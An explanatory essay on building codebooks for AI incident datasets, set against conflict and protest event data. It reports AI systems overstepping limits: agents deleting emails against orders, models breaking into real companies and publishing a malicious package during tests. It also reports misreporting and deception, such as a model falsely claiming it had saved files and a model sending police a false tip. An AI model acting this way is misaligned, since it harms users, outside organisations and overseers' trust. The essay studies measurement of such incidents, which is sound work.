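# Building reliable codebooks for AI incident datasets

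## How a real event becomes a row in a dataset

An AI incident dataset records events in which an AI system helped cause harm or nearly did. Each row describes one event, with columns for details such as the date, the system, the company behind it and the harm. The people who compile these datasets rarely see the events themselves and work from news articles, court filings, company disclosures and social media posts. They follow a codebook, a set of written rules for which events to include and how to fill in each column. Researchers and campaigners now cite the resulting counts as evidence that AI systems are getting harder to control.

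One such count comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) reported that monthly "scheming-related incidents" rose 4.9-fold in the five months to March 2026. They use "scheming" to mean the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer does not share. The wider category of scheming-related incidents includes credible reports of misaligned behaviour, covert behaviour or both.

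That rise shows that AI systems are behaving worse only if three other things stayed about the same between October and March. The first is exposure, the amount people used AI agents. Five times the use of unchanged software will produce roughly five times the incidents, even though the failure rate (incidents per unit of exposure) stays the same. The second is the reporting rate, the share of real incidents that leave a usable public trace. The third is the share of those traces that the Observatory's search and scoring picked up. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that wider use of agents or a change in reporting habits could account for some of the growth. To judge how much, we need to know how an event becomes a row in the dataset.

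### From event to row

After an event happens, someone notices it and reports it. The compilers find the report, screen it, code it, merge it with other reports of the same event and publish the result. The Observatory's figures show how much drops out after a report becomes public.

| Stage | What remains | Count | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Posts on X that match a query | 3,391,950 | Keyword rules |
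| Screening | Posts that may concern scheming | 183,420 | A cheap, fast language model |
| Coding | Credible reports | 895 | Claude Opus 4.6, scoring from 0 to 9 |
| Merging | Incidents | 698 | Text-matching software, then a review of the larger groups |

The table starts at the search, and most of the selection may already have happened by then. In one incident that passed every stage, an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents, deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while the user kept ordering it to stop. That behaviour was impossible to miss. In another of the Observatory's cases, Claude Opus 4.6 told a user that it had saved some files to disk and confirmed this twice when asked. It had kept them only in its context window, the text a model can process at one time, and the user lost the data when the software compressed that text. If no data had been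 lost, the user would have had little reason to check. Covert behaviour is the hardest to notice, so the dataset is likely to have the least data on the conduct that the Observatory exists to find.

Automated monitoring inside companies does not catch every incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

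Someone then has to tell the public. The email user posted on X, as software developers often do. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that developers using AI at work posted most of the Observatory's cases that year. A developer whose employer forbids sharing screenshots posts nothing. Companies decide how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026), and they may have a very large number of events to choose from. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) relays an Axios story that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour.

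To find public reports, the Observatory searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained either a word or phrase linked to scheming ("lie", "without permission") or an expression of alarm ("yikes"), and included an image or a link to a shared chat. It required an image or link because it wanted transcripts of what the system wrote, rather than users' accounts of it. The search misses incidents described only in plain text, however carefully, and those reported only on Reddit.

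Most of the 3.4 million posts had nothing to do with scheming. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, removed 94.6% of the total. The paper's abstract calls the remaining 183,420 posts "transcripts", which is too generous a term for posts that a lenient filter did not reject. Elsewhere, the paper says that such reports may or may not be credible.

Coding fills in the dataset's columns for each post. Claude Opus 4.6 read each surviving post with its images and wrote a short summary of the behaviour. It also recorded which AI models and companies the post named, rated the harm, and scored the strength of the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot for which a scheming-related explanation is more plausible than a mundane one. About one in 205 screened posts reached a 5.

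There were 112 credible posts about the same event, in which an AI agent ran out of control in an email inbox. Without merging, that event would have made up an eighth of the dataset. Merging reduced the total from 895 entries to 698, and this event accounted for 111 of the 197 entries removed.

A published count can become a report for another dataset. In August 2026, a news story about the Observatory's July total of more than 300 incidents reached the AI monitor of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. The monitor recorded it as a single row, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), under the heading "AI Incident". The row's explanation, which the monitor marks as AI-generated, lists injury to persons through cyberattacks among the harms. Yet the Observatory had stressed, as Eastern Eye reported, that most of its incidents did no significant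 real-world harm.

### Validity, reliability, bias and random error

These four terms cover most of what can go wrong along the way.

A measure is valid if it captures what researchers want to know about. In one of the Observatory's cases, a user asked Antigravity, Google's coding agent, to clear a cache, and it erased the user's entire D: drive. If the agent simply misread the request, a row that counts the case as misalignment has recorded a lack of ability instead. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that limits of ability may explain their more severe cases better than scheming does.

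Coding is reliable when the same material gets the same score each time. If one coder scores a screenshot 4 and another scores it 5, a cut-off of 5 means only the second coder would count it as an incident. Such disagreements matter for the Observatory because 516 of its 698 incidents scored exactly 5, and a cut-off of 6 would have left 182. Reliable scores aren't necessarily valid, since a model that mistakes every sarcastic screenshot for deceit will make the same mistake on a second reading.

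Bias is error in a consistent direction. A dataset drawn from posts on X includes many reports from programmers and few from hospital patients, so it contains many incidents involving coding agents and very few involving medical chatbots. Collecting ten times as many posts from X would make estimates more precise but would not reduce this bias.

Random error raises the count on some days and lowers it on others, with no consistent direction. For example, someone who would normally have posted about a deleted folder is on a train without a signal, and posts the next day or forgets. Over many months, these errors largely cancel out. Random error is the only one of the four problems that a larger sample reliably reduces, and the one that significance tests are designed to handle.

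A steady bias does little damage to a claim about a trend. If users always post about one incident in a hundred, the count is far too low, but its growth rate is right. If they post about one in a hundred in October and five in a hundred in March, the count grows fivefold even though the software behaves as before. Readers of the Observatory's curve therefore need to know whether the share of missing incidents changed, more than how large it is.

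### The datasets

Five AI datasets recur in what follows, and they differ a good deal in how much a person has to do with each row.

The AI Incident Database relies on manual work more than the other large databases do. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs it, and human editors record alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system played a part. Editors file each source as a report and then either attach it to an existing incident or open a new one, under the rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). The numbering on the database's home page had reached 1697 by September 2026. The Observatory's July total would not have become an incident under the guide's default rules, because editors normally leave out aggregate claims that they cannot break down into identifiable events.

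The OECD runs its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor as an evidence base for policymakers. The monitor counts harms, and circumstances that could lead to harm, reported in the news, and uses software to classify them.

Charlie Pownall founded AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), an independent repository. Its volunteer editors work by hand and cover a wider range of events, including public controversies and events that could have caused harm.

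The MIT AI Incident Tracker is part of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a research project that catalogues AI risks. It uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's records by cause, type of risk and severity. Because the tracker reuses those records, a trend that appears in both the tracker and the database is only one piece of evidence.

The Loss of Control Observatory, as described above, counts scheming-related incidents on X and leaves nearly all of the coding to language models.

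The conflict and protest datasets are event data, meaning that each row is one dated event, such as a battle or a march. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program at Uppsala University in Sweden produces the Georeferenced Event Dataset (UCDP GED). Its staff read news and specialist sources and code individual events of deadly organised violence. ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data), an independent non-profit, also relies on human researchers, but it counts political violence and protest whether or not anybody died.

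START, a research centre at the University of Maryland, produces the Global Terrorism Database, which lists terrorist attacks since 1970. In the database's later years, software has filtered news reports and people have coded the ones that remained.

Two academic projects track unrest. Nils Weidmann and Espen Geelmuyden Rød built the Mass Mobilization in Autocracies Database at the University of Konstanz to count protests under authoritarian governments. Human coders fill in a separate record for each news report before anyone combines the records into events, so users can see where reports of the same protest conflict. Idean Salehyan and Cullen Hendrix started the Social Conflict Analysis Database (SCAD) at the University of Texas's Strauss Center. Its coders search news-agency stories for protests, riots, strikes and smaller-scale violence in Africa and parts of Latin America.

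Kalev Leetaru's GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, uses software to extract events of every kind from the world's news every fifteen minutes, and no person checks the individual rows.

### What carries over from conflict data, and what does not

People who count battles, like people who count AI failures, did not witness the events they record. They depend on journalists, who reach some places more easily than others. They may receive a dozen reports of one attack and have to recognize that all of them describe the same event. Their coders disagree, and their rules change. They have had decades to develop ways of handling these problems, and the results are visible in their data. *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) describes low, best and high estimates of the deaths in each event, and a column that records how precisely the location is known,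 from an exact spot to only the country.

The Uppsala team is also open about a choice that most builders of AI datasets have not yet faced. Högbladh writes that the goal is a tool for comparing patterns and trends, not the most complete and accurate picture of a given conflict at a given moment. The criteria for including an event have therefore stayed the same from version 1.5 to version 26.1. For showing that something is rising, an undercount that stays even across the years is more useful than a fuller record whose coverage keeps improving, because better coverage looks the same in the data as an increase in events.

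A death is easier to define than a misaligned act. An event in the Uppsala conflict data requires armed force by an organised actor and at least one direct death, at a stated place and time. Sources disagree about how many people died and who killed them, which is why the dataset gives three estimates of deaths, but these are disagreements about physical facts. To code an act as misaligned, someone has to know what the user asked for, what the developer permitted and whether the system understood either. Deleting a folder is misaligned if the user forbade it but not if the user requested it, and a cropped screenshot may not show which instruction the user gave.

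The other problem is that software changes under the same name. The Uppsala data use a single identifier for the fight between the government of Uganda and a rebel group called UNRF II from 1996 to 1998, and the parties were recognisably the same throughout. The name "Claude", by contrast, covers several models. During the Observatory's five months, Anthropic released Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and Google released two new versions of Gemini. A company may also alter a product because of an incident, as Replit did with its coding agent after a widely shared failure in 2025. The Observatory's coding model records whichever AI models a post names, but some posts name none, and a few of the incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe in detail involve only "an AI system". Two rows that share a product name may therefore describe different models with different permissions, and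 later coders cannot distinguish them if the source gives no version.

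## Definitions and inclusion thresholds

A codebook must define which events belong in the dataset before anyone can code them, whether they are battles or cases of AI agents misbehaving. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) defines an event as the use of armed force by an organised actor against another organised actor or civilians, causing at least one direct death at a stated place and time. Högbladh's UCDP codebook gives a separate rule for nearly every term in this definition.

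### The Uppsala definition, term by term

"Armed force" is the use of arms to improve a party's position in the conflict. Arms can be any material means, including sticks, stones, fire and water as well as rifles. An "organised actor" may be a government or a group that has announced a name for itself. Groups without a name qualify only if they fight other unnamed groups and their clashes form a clear pattern. If unidentified gunmen shoot a shopkeeper, coders therefore record no event unless they can work out which group the gunmen belonged to.

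UCDP defines a "direct death" as one that results from combat or from violence against civilians. An event qualifies for inclusion if any of its three death estimates (low, best or high) is at least one. Coders can record the place as a whole province and the date as a span of several days if the sources give nothing more precise.

The dataset also requires that the two opponents, or the attacker in the case of violence against civilians, caused at least 25 deaths in some calendar year, although the definition does not mention this. If they did, the dataset includes all their fatal events, even those from years below the threshold. For example, the Ugandan government and the rebels of UNRF II met the threshold only in 1997, but their clashes of 1996 and 1998 are also included. A column marks whether each event falls in a year that met the threshold.

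### What a wider scope does to the count

ACLED does not require a death, an identifiable actor or an annual minimum for inclusion, and it also covers riots, protests and some non-violent events such as troop movements. For example, ACLED's coders filed a raid in Burundi under "violence against civilians" after rebels stole about 51 cows from a farm and shot another 17 cows dead.

That example comes from *In Data We Trust?* (Eck, 2012), which compares the violent events each project recorded in Africa from 1997 to 2010.

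| Country | ACLED | UCDP |
|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | 3,399 | 40 |
| South Africa | 859 | 13 |
| Somalia | 3,638 | 1,499 |
| Algeria | 798 | 2,371 |
| All African countries | 34,742 | 11,418 |

ACLED records 85 times as many events in Zimbabwe as UCDP does. All 40 of UCDP's events there are attacks on civilians, as are 3,363 of ACLED's. The two projects cover the same kind of violence but use different thresholds for including an event.

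In South Africa, Eck traced most of the gap to the rule on actors. Excluding events with an unidentified party reduces ACLED's count from 859 to 92. Most of those 92 events either caused no deaths or involved violence that UCDP does not treat as armed conflict, such as protesters killing police. Minor counting rules also affect the totals. When a newspaper reported three weeks of fighting in a region, ACLED's coders entered 21 events, one for each day, while UCDP's coders entered a single three-week event.

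Algeria is the exception, because ACLED recorded fewer events there than UCDP despite its wider definition. An attack deadly enough for UCDP should also have met ACLED's rules, so ACLED's coders must have missed events or combined them. Eck calls the result surprising and does not explain it, but did check the coding of one year's events in Algeria and a different year's in Burundi. In Algeria, 52% of ACLED's events had at least one error, against 5% of UCDP's. In Burundi, the figures were 25% and 2%. Many of the errors were locations coded more precisely than the source supported. Those two countries were among the few where ACLED's notes were long enough to check, so the error rates may not hold elsewhere, and they describe ACLED as it was in 2012. Still, a gap between two datasets is evidence about their definitions only once someone has ruled out differences in searching and coding.

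### The dispute between ACLED and Uppsala

Eck, who works in the Uppsala department that produces the UCDP data, left the choice between ACLED and UCDP to users. ACLED's broad criteria make it less clear what counts as an event, while UCDP's strict criteria exclude many of the unclear events that occur in wars.

In 2023, Clionadh Raleigh, who created ACLED, argued with Roudabeh Kishi and Andrew Linke that datasets that apply old definitions to new events miss whole forms of violence. Their leading example was Mexico in 2021, where ACLED recorded 6,739 civilian deaths and, they wrote, UCDP recorded 28. They attributed the gap to UCDP's rules on actors, since unnamed gangs do much of the killing. They also pointed to Madagascar, where assassins killed at least four mayors in 2020 and UCDP recorded none of the killings, and to the Philippines, where vigilantes with links to the security forces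 were killing drug suspects.

Öberg (2025), UCDP's director, replied in *Measurement Sophistry* that the comparison wrongly assumes UCDP tries to measure all political violence. UCDP measures only conflicts that involve a state, conflicts between non-state groups, and one-sided attacks on civilians. A measure's validity depends on its purpose, and adding every other kind of violence makes the measure worse for someone studying civil war.

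Öberg also disputes the numbers. The 28 deaths in Mexico are only those in the one-sided category, and UCDP's full count for Mexico that year was almost 19,000. Coders had identified 110 of the dead as civilians and 262 as gang members, and recorded the rest as unknown. ACLED's total, which Öberg calculates from a percentage in the 2023 article, was about 8,300. The article gave the 28 deaths as 0.15% of UCDP's total, which implies about 18,700 deaths, so its own figures showed that UCDP had not overlooked the killing. The projects disagreed about how confidently a coder can tell a dead civilian from a dead gang member, which is a question of classification separate from the inclusion threshold.

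The ACLED researchers also wrote that UCDP had no record of the Pokot militia in Kenya. But according to Öberg, UCDP lists nine conflicts involving the Pokot between 1997 and 2020, with more than twice as many deaths as ACLED.

The objections based on Madagascar and the Philippines still stand. Öberg accepts the comparison for Madagascar and correctly replies that such events, like the Philippine killings, lie outside UCDP's scope. But UCDP's count therefore excludes real deaths, including those of the mayors, and anyone who reads it as a measure of political danger in Madagascar will underestimate that danger. The ACLED researchers have shown that UCDP is the wrong tool for that question, but not that it measures armed conflict badly. Everyone in this debate builds one of the datasets or works with people who do, so the points that outsiders can check in the published data, such as the Pokot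 records, deserve the most weight.

Öberg has the better argument on trends. If a definition widens each time violence takes a new form, nobody can tell how much of an increase comes from more violence and how much from the wider definition. But a fixed definition can show a decline while violence moves into forms it excludes. For example, a codebook written for chatbots that mislead their users would yield few new rows even as agents began to delete files.

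A wide scope also requires more complete sources. National and international media pick up local news of deaths far more reliably than local news of small protests. Croicu and Eck (2022), whom Öberg cites, compared ACLED's records of troop movements in Darfur with those of the peacekeeping mission there and found no overlap. AI datasets that include failures without harm are likely to have the same problem.

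### Harm, near harm and hazard

Compilers of AI incident datasets have no measure as easy to count as deaths. Editors of the AI Incident Database use five questions from version 2 of Atherton and McGregor's guide (October 2026). Editors ask whether there was a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system in it, whether that system helped to cause the harm, whether there was actual harm or a credible near harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, and whether at least one source supports the essentials.

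To judge cause, editors use a but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. The AI need not be the main cause. But if a company gathers employee data for an AI project and exposes it through an ordinary lapse in access controls, editors exclude the leak because it would have happened without any AI.

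A chain of events counts as near harm only if it could readily have led to harm and something outside the system stopped it. Editors record an incident when a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not when the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because then a built-in safeguard worked.

Excluding most events that a product's own monitor blocks is sensible for a database of harm, but it causes problems for anyone counting alignment failures. Suppose an agent tries to wipe a customer's server against instructions. The event is a near harm if an engineer shuts the agent down, but usually not if the monitor blocks the command. As companies install better monitors, the number of recorded near harms will fall even if agents attempt the same thing just as often.

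The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is defined the same way, except that the harm "could plausibly" follow, and near misses count as hazards.

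The case of the robot and the worker at the power switch is therefore an incident in the AI Incident Database but a hazard under the OECD's definitions. Totals of "AI incidents" from the two are not comparable, even if both projects find the same events. The OECD's wording is also looser, since it covers circumstances as well as events and includes no but-for test. Perset and Aranda meant to let each jurisdiction decide how much of the range to cover. That helps governments agree on vocabulary, but a coder still has to decide how plausible a harm must be before a circumstance counts as a hazard.

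### When a test becomes an incident

In 2026, AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. Anthropic assessed four such cases that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

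Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into an outside system.

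These are incidents under the AI Incident Database's rules, because the systems gained actual unauthorised access to real companies. Atherton and McGregor exclude benchmark failures that "remain inside testing", but they count cases in which a system's unsafe authority produces such access. The database's editors had already classified the Mythos 5 case as an incident in August, before version 2 of the guide came out. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026), Anthropic had not disclosed when the break-in happened, so the editors dated it 30 July, the day of the announcement. The company had said only that its cases went back as far as April. A break-in from the spring may therefore appear as a July event on a monthly chart.

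The break-ins by Anthropic's models during security tests are also incidents under the OECD's definitions, because the definitions cover development as well as use, and Perset and Aranda class financial and reputational damage to organisations as harm to property. The OECD's monitor so applies the label "AI Incident" to both *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). The two rows describe the same break-ins, but one lists the harms as human rights and reputation, and the other lists them as property and reputation.

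A Google case is harder to classify. In May 2026, during a similar test, a Gemini model entered protected systems at three real companies and stopped each time after identifying the target as real. Google said that no harm resulted. The case is Incident 1700 in the AI Incident Database's list for *Cybersecurity AI systems*. It cannot have qualified as a near harm, because nothing outside the model intervened. It belongs in the database only if unauthorised access is itself a harm, as the guide's passage on security implies. Under the OECD's definitions, inclusion again depends on whether entry without damage harms property or breaches a protected right, which Perset and Aranda do not settle.

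The OECD's monitor has applied the term "incident" more broadly than its own definitions allow. One row, *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), groups break-ins and attempted attacks by models from several companies. According to its AI-generated explanation, attempts to cause harm count as incidents even if they were contained without damage. Those attempts are near misses, so they should be classed as hazards. The row as a whole still qualifies as an incident because it also covers a real breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

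The table applies the written rules to five versions of the same behaviour.

| What the model does during a test | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Enters a real company's system and takes data | Incident | Incident |
| Enters a real system, then stops without doing damage | Incident, if access alone is a harm | Incident if access alone is a harm, otherwise hazard |
| Attacks a real company, whose staff stop it just in time | Incident (near harm) | Hazard (near miss) |
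| Tries to reach a real company, but the test's own safeguards hold | Usually a test result | Hazard, if harm was plausible |
| Attacks a simulated company | Test result | Hazard at most |

When Anthropic recreated elements of the break-ins in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. These are test results, but the behaviour resembles what put Mythos 5 in the database. The number of such incidents therefore depends on both how models behave and how often testers leave a connection open.

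These rules also don't depend on whether the model was misaligned. In July, Anthropic judged its first three cases to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. By September, after rerunning the models from various points in the transcripts and examining their internal activity, it had concluded that the models were misaligned. They had read the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had pursued the task recklessly. The database's editors did not have to reconsider including the cases. If the compilers of a dataset of alignment failures had followed Anthropic's view, they would have left all three out in July and added them in September. A threshold based on harm gives a steadier count, but the count is less informative about alignment. The Loss of Control Observatory made the opposite choice with its score for evidence of scheming.

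### A stable core inside a wide collection

A narrow definition that never changes makes years comparable, but it can miss new forms of failure. A wide definition catches them but mixes them with many other incidents. Eck points out that the massacre of more than 8,000 people at Srebrenica and a sniper's killing of one person in Sarajevo would each be one event in ACLED. Similarly, in an AI incident dataset with a wide definition, a deleted test folder and a stolen customer database would each add one to the monthly total.

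Compilers can avoid much of this dilemma by collecting widely and marking the records that meet a fixed core definition. UCDP already does this on a small scale, keeping fatal events from years with fewer than 25 deaths and including a column for active years that lets users drop them. When Eck examined ACLED, it had no identifying codes for actors or conflicts, so users had great difficulty picking out the events of a particular war.

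For AI incidents, the useful columns would record whether harm occurred, what stopped it if it did not, whether the event took place in a test, and whether it affected anyone outside the test. A user could reconstruct most of the AI Incident Database's rule or the OECD's from those columns and compare incidents that meet the same definition. The compilers could then define a core set of cases for tracking trends. This set might include only cases in which an AI system acted on a real system without permission from that system's owner, as confirmed by a log or an admission by the company. All four Anthropic cases and the Gemini case would qualify. The attacks on simulated companies would stay in the wider collection, where researchers could still study them.

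Marking core cases keeps their definition constant, but the search can still change. Compilers who start looking harder for near misses will also find more core cases, so they need to mark separately any case the usual search would not have found.

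## Which incidents get reported, and by whom

Coders can apply a definition only to events that somebody reports. Researchers who study protests through newspapers distinguish two biases in reporting. Selection bias means that the events that reach the news differ consistently from those that don't. An AI incident dataset has this problem if it misses cases where an agent deletes a folder and nobody notices. Description bias means that reports get details wrong in a consistent direction, for example when users post about a deletion but leave out that they told the agent to free up disk space.

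### Evidence from protests and wars

Researchers learned which protests newspapers tend to cover by comparing newspaper reports with police records. Earl and colleagues (2004) reviewed the early comparisons, and Demarest and Langer (2019), in *How Events Enter (or Not) Data Sets*, combine that review with later ones. Newspapers are more likely to cover a protest if it is large, if it involves violence or arrests, if the organisers employ public relations staff, or if someone prominent takes part. A single newspaper usually covers no more than 20–40% of the protests in police records.

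News outlets are also less likely to report distant events. In the comparisons that Demarest and Langer collected, international news reports covered 1.5–5% of the protests and riots that national newspapers covered, but about 25% of the lethal events. Within a country, events in remote places are less likely to be reported, partly because news travels less easily from areas without mobile phone coverage.

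An undercount leaves trends intact only if it is constant, and different sources can show different trends. In Guatemala, Davenport and Ball (2002) found that human rights groups documented more state violence than newspapers did, and that the rises and falls in the two records came at different times. Interviews differed from both.

Earl and colleagues divide descriptions of events into hard news (who did what, when, where and why) and soft news, such as interpretations of causes and portrayals of the people involved. Hard news is supposed to be reported more accurately, and a comparison of media reports with police records in Washington, DC, partly supports this. Agreement exceeded 0.98 for the date of a protest but only 0.61 for its size. Activists have reason to exaggerate the size of a crowd, and police have reason to understate it.

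Weidmann (2015) ran a similar check on data about the war in Afghanistan, comparing the US military's own records, published by WikiLeaks, with the Uppsala event data, which relied entirely on media sources for this war. Where both recorded an event, the media-based location was within 50 km of the military's about 80% of the time, and Weidmann advised against using the data for any finer analysis. Casualty figures matched in about half of the events and usually differed little in the rest. For most events, the military's figure fell between Uppsala's low and high estimates. When it fell outside that range, Uppsala's estimates were more often higher than the military's figure.

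Selection was a larger problem than inaccurate description. Demarest and Langer report that international news covered 28.5% of the lethal events in the military data. They warn that armies keep records for their own purposes, so the military data are a second source rather than the truth. Still, the news missed most of the deadly events and described the ones it covered fairly well.

AI incident data probably don't share that second strength. "The agent deleted the folder" is hard news, but "the agent lied about it" is partly an interpretation. The Loss of Control Observatory's score depends on such interpretations.

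### Total Event Error

Demarest and Langer's Total Event Error framework covers errors from the choice of source to the final analysis. They adapted it from survey research, where some people never answer the questionnaire and others give wrong answers. An event dataset likewise has errors of representation (events that are missing or don't belong) and errors of measurement (wrong details). Both kinds can occur at each of six steps, as bias or as random error. The AI examples below are illustrations.

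| Step | Error of representation | Error of measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing sources | A search of X misses a hospital's complaint to its supplier | Users leave out their own instructions |
| Choosing reports | A search for images misses accounts in plain text | A cropped screenshot hides a permission |
| Writing the codebook | A vague threshold admits ordinary software bugs | Two categories of harm overlap |
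| Coding | A coder overlooks an incident deep in a long thread | A coder takes a joke for a confession |
| Comparing with outside records | Company logs have gaps too | The company's account plays down the harm |
| Adjusting the data | Weights that suit X are applied to court cases | An editor substitutes the publication date for an unknown event date |

These errors can reinforce one another. Coders tend to overlook small events, which newspapers already under-report, so careless coding makes the selection bias worse.

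Errors can also add events to a dataset. *An agenda for addressing bias in conflict data* (Miller, Kishi and colleagues, 2022), written by curators of the Global Terrorism Database and ACLED, describes automated datasets that record an old attack as a new event because journalists covered its anniversary. It also points out that records of sexual violence in war may have increased because policymakers began to pay attention to it. Records of AI agents escaping control could increase for the same reason, now that the subject is in the news. Adding more outlets won't necessarily help, since additional international media mostly report the same major events.

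### News reports

Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that news coverage favours incidents that are new, emotive, centred on a person, or seriously and measurably harmful. A chatbot that encourages a suicide will get far more coverage than a coding agent that gives itself permission to edit files. Reports can also take weeks or months to reach a database. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that conventional databases under-represent scheming. That's likely, but news selection is only part of the reason. Most of the Observatory's incidents did little harm, so many would fall short of the AI Incident Database's threshold even if newspapers covered them.

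Pooling the existing databases produces mostly news-based data. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three of them and removed duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. The OECD's news-based monitor supplied 6,129 of these, and the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC together supplied the other 2,872.

### Posts on X

The Observatory chose X because many people who use AI at work post there, as do people interested in AI safety. Both groups are good at spotting an agent that exceeds its permissions. But people interested in AI safety are also looking for such behaviour, and they may describe an ordinary bug as deception.

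Dramatic posts attract attention, which gives users a reason to exaggerate or even fake a screenshot. Links to a shared chat are much harder to fake because the AI company hosts the conversation. The Observatory instructed its coding model to mark down jokes, memes, promotional posts and cases with unclear context. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that some inauthentic reports may remain, and suggest contacting the people who posted the reports when researchers need more certainty.

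The Observatory's scoring also favours behaviour in public. Its only incident to score 8 out of 9 involved an agent that offered code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The maintainer wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later released its instructions. An agent that manipulated someone in a private company's chat could behave just as badly but leave too little evidence for a high score. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no clear case of a model whose stated reasoning differed from its real reasoning, possibly because users can't see the difference.

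### Court filings

Atherton and McGregor tell the AI Incident Database's editors to start a record, where possible, from a primary public document such as a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company disclosure. Independent journalism is the next choice, and first-hand social media posts the last. A court filing names the parties, has a firm date and stays available. Sometimes the filing is itself the incident, as when the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated errors.

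A complaint, however, gives one side's case. The guide therefore has editors write "allegedly" while a lawsuit is pending, and keep the word after a settlement in which nobody admits wrongdoing. Court records also leave out harms too small or too widely spread to be worth a lawsuit, such as a deleted folder. When the date of the harm is unknown, editors may use the date of the lawsuit instead, which can make an incident appear on a chart months or years after it happened.

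### Company disclosures

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors in their filings about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether these filings cover harms from AI. They matched 1,901 incidents to filings by the companies that provided or deployed the systems. In half the cases, the company did not disclose the type of risk involved, either before the incident or in its next periodic filing.

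Disclosure depended heavily on who bore the harm. The filings disclosed the relevant risk type for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on. The 67% figure overstates the companies' openness, because a general warning about faulty AI can count as disclosure. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves.

AI developers also publish reports about their own models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covered four kinds of behaviour. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.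 It withheld the names of the affected organisations and limited the detail it gave, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while it was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. In the tip, it claimed to recall seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page about the murder contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

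Without Anthropic's disclosure, the false tip would probably never have entered any dataset. The tip system marked it as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them. There was also no angry user or victim to publicize it.

The coverage also understates the delay in detecting and reporting the tip. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) repeats the figure. But Fortune dates the tip to 18 July and the company's call to the police to the Wednesday before its article, 7 October, which makes the delay 81 days, closer to three months than two. A coder should calculate the delay from the dates and record separately when the company found the tip and when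 it told anyone.

### Why a company that looks harder appears worse

Suppose two companies each have 200 undiscovered incidents in their records. One reviews a random 1% of its records and finds about two. The other reviews a random half and finds about 100. If both publish everything they find, the company that reviewed more of its records will appear to have about 50 times as many incidents.

Anthropic's count of break-ins during security tests rose from three to four in September 2026, eight months after the fourth break-in happened. The company began reviewing transcripts on 23 July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three break-ins but missed a batch of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that batch in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an outside organisation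 that evaluates AI models, and found the fourth break-in, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and this found no further case of similar severity.

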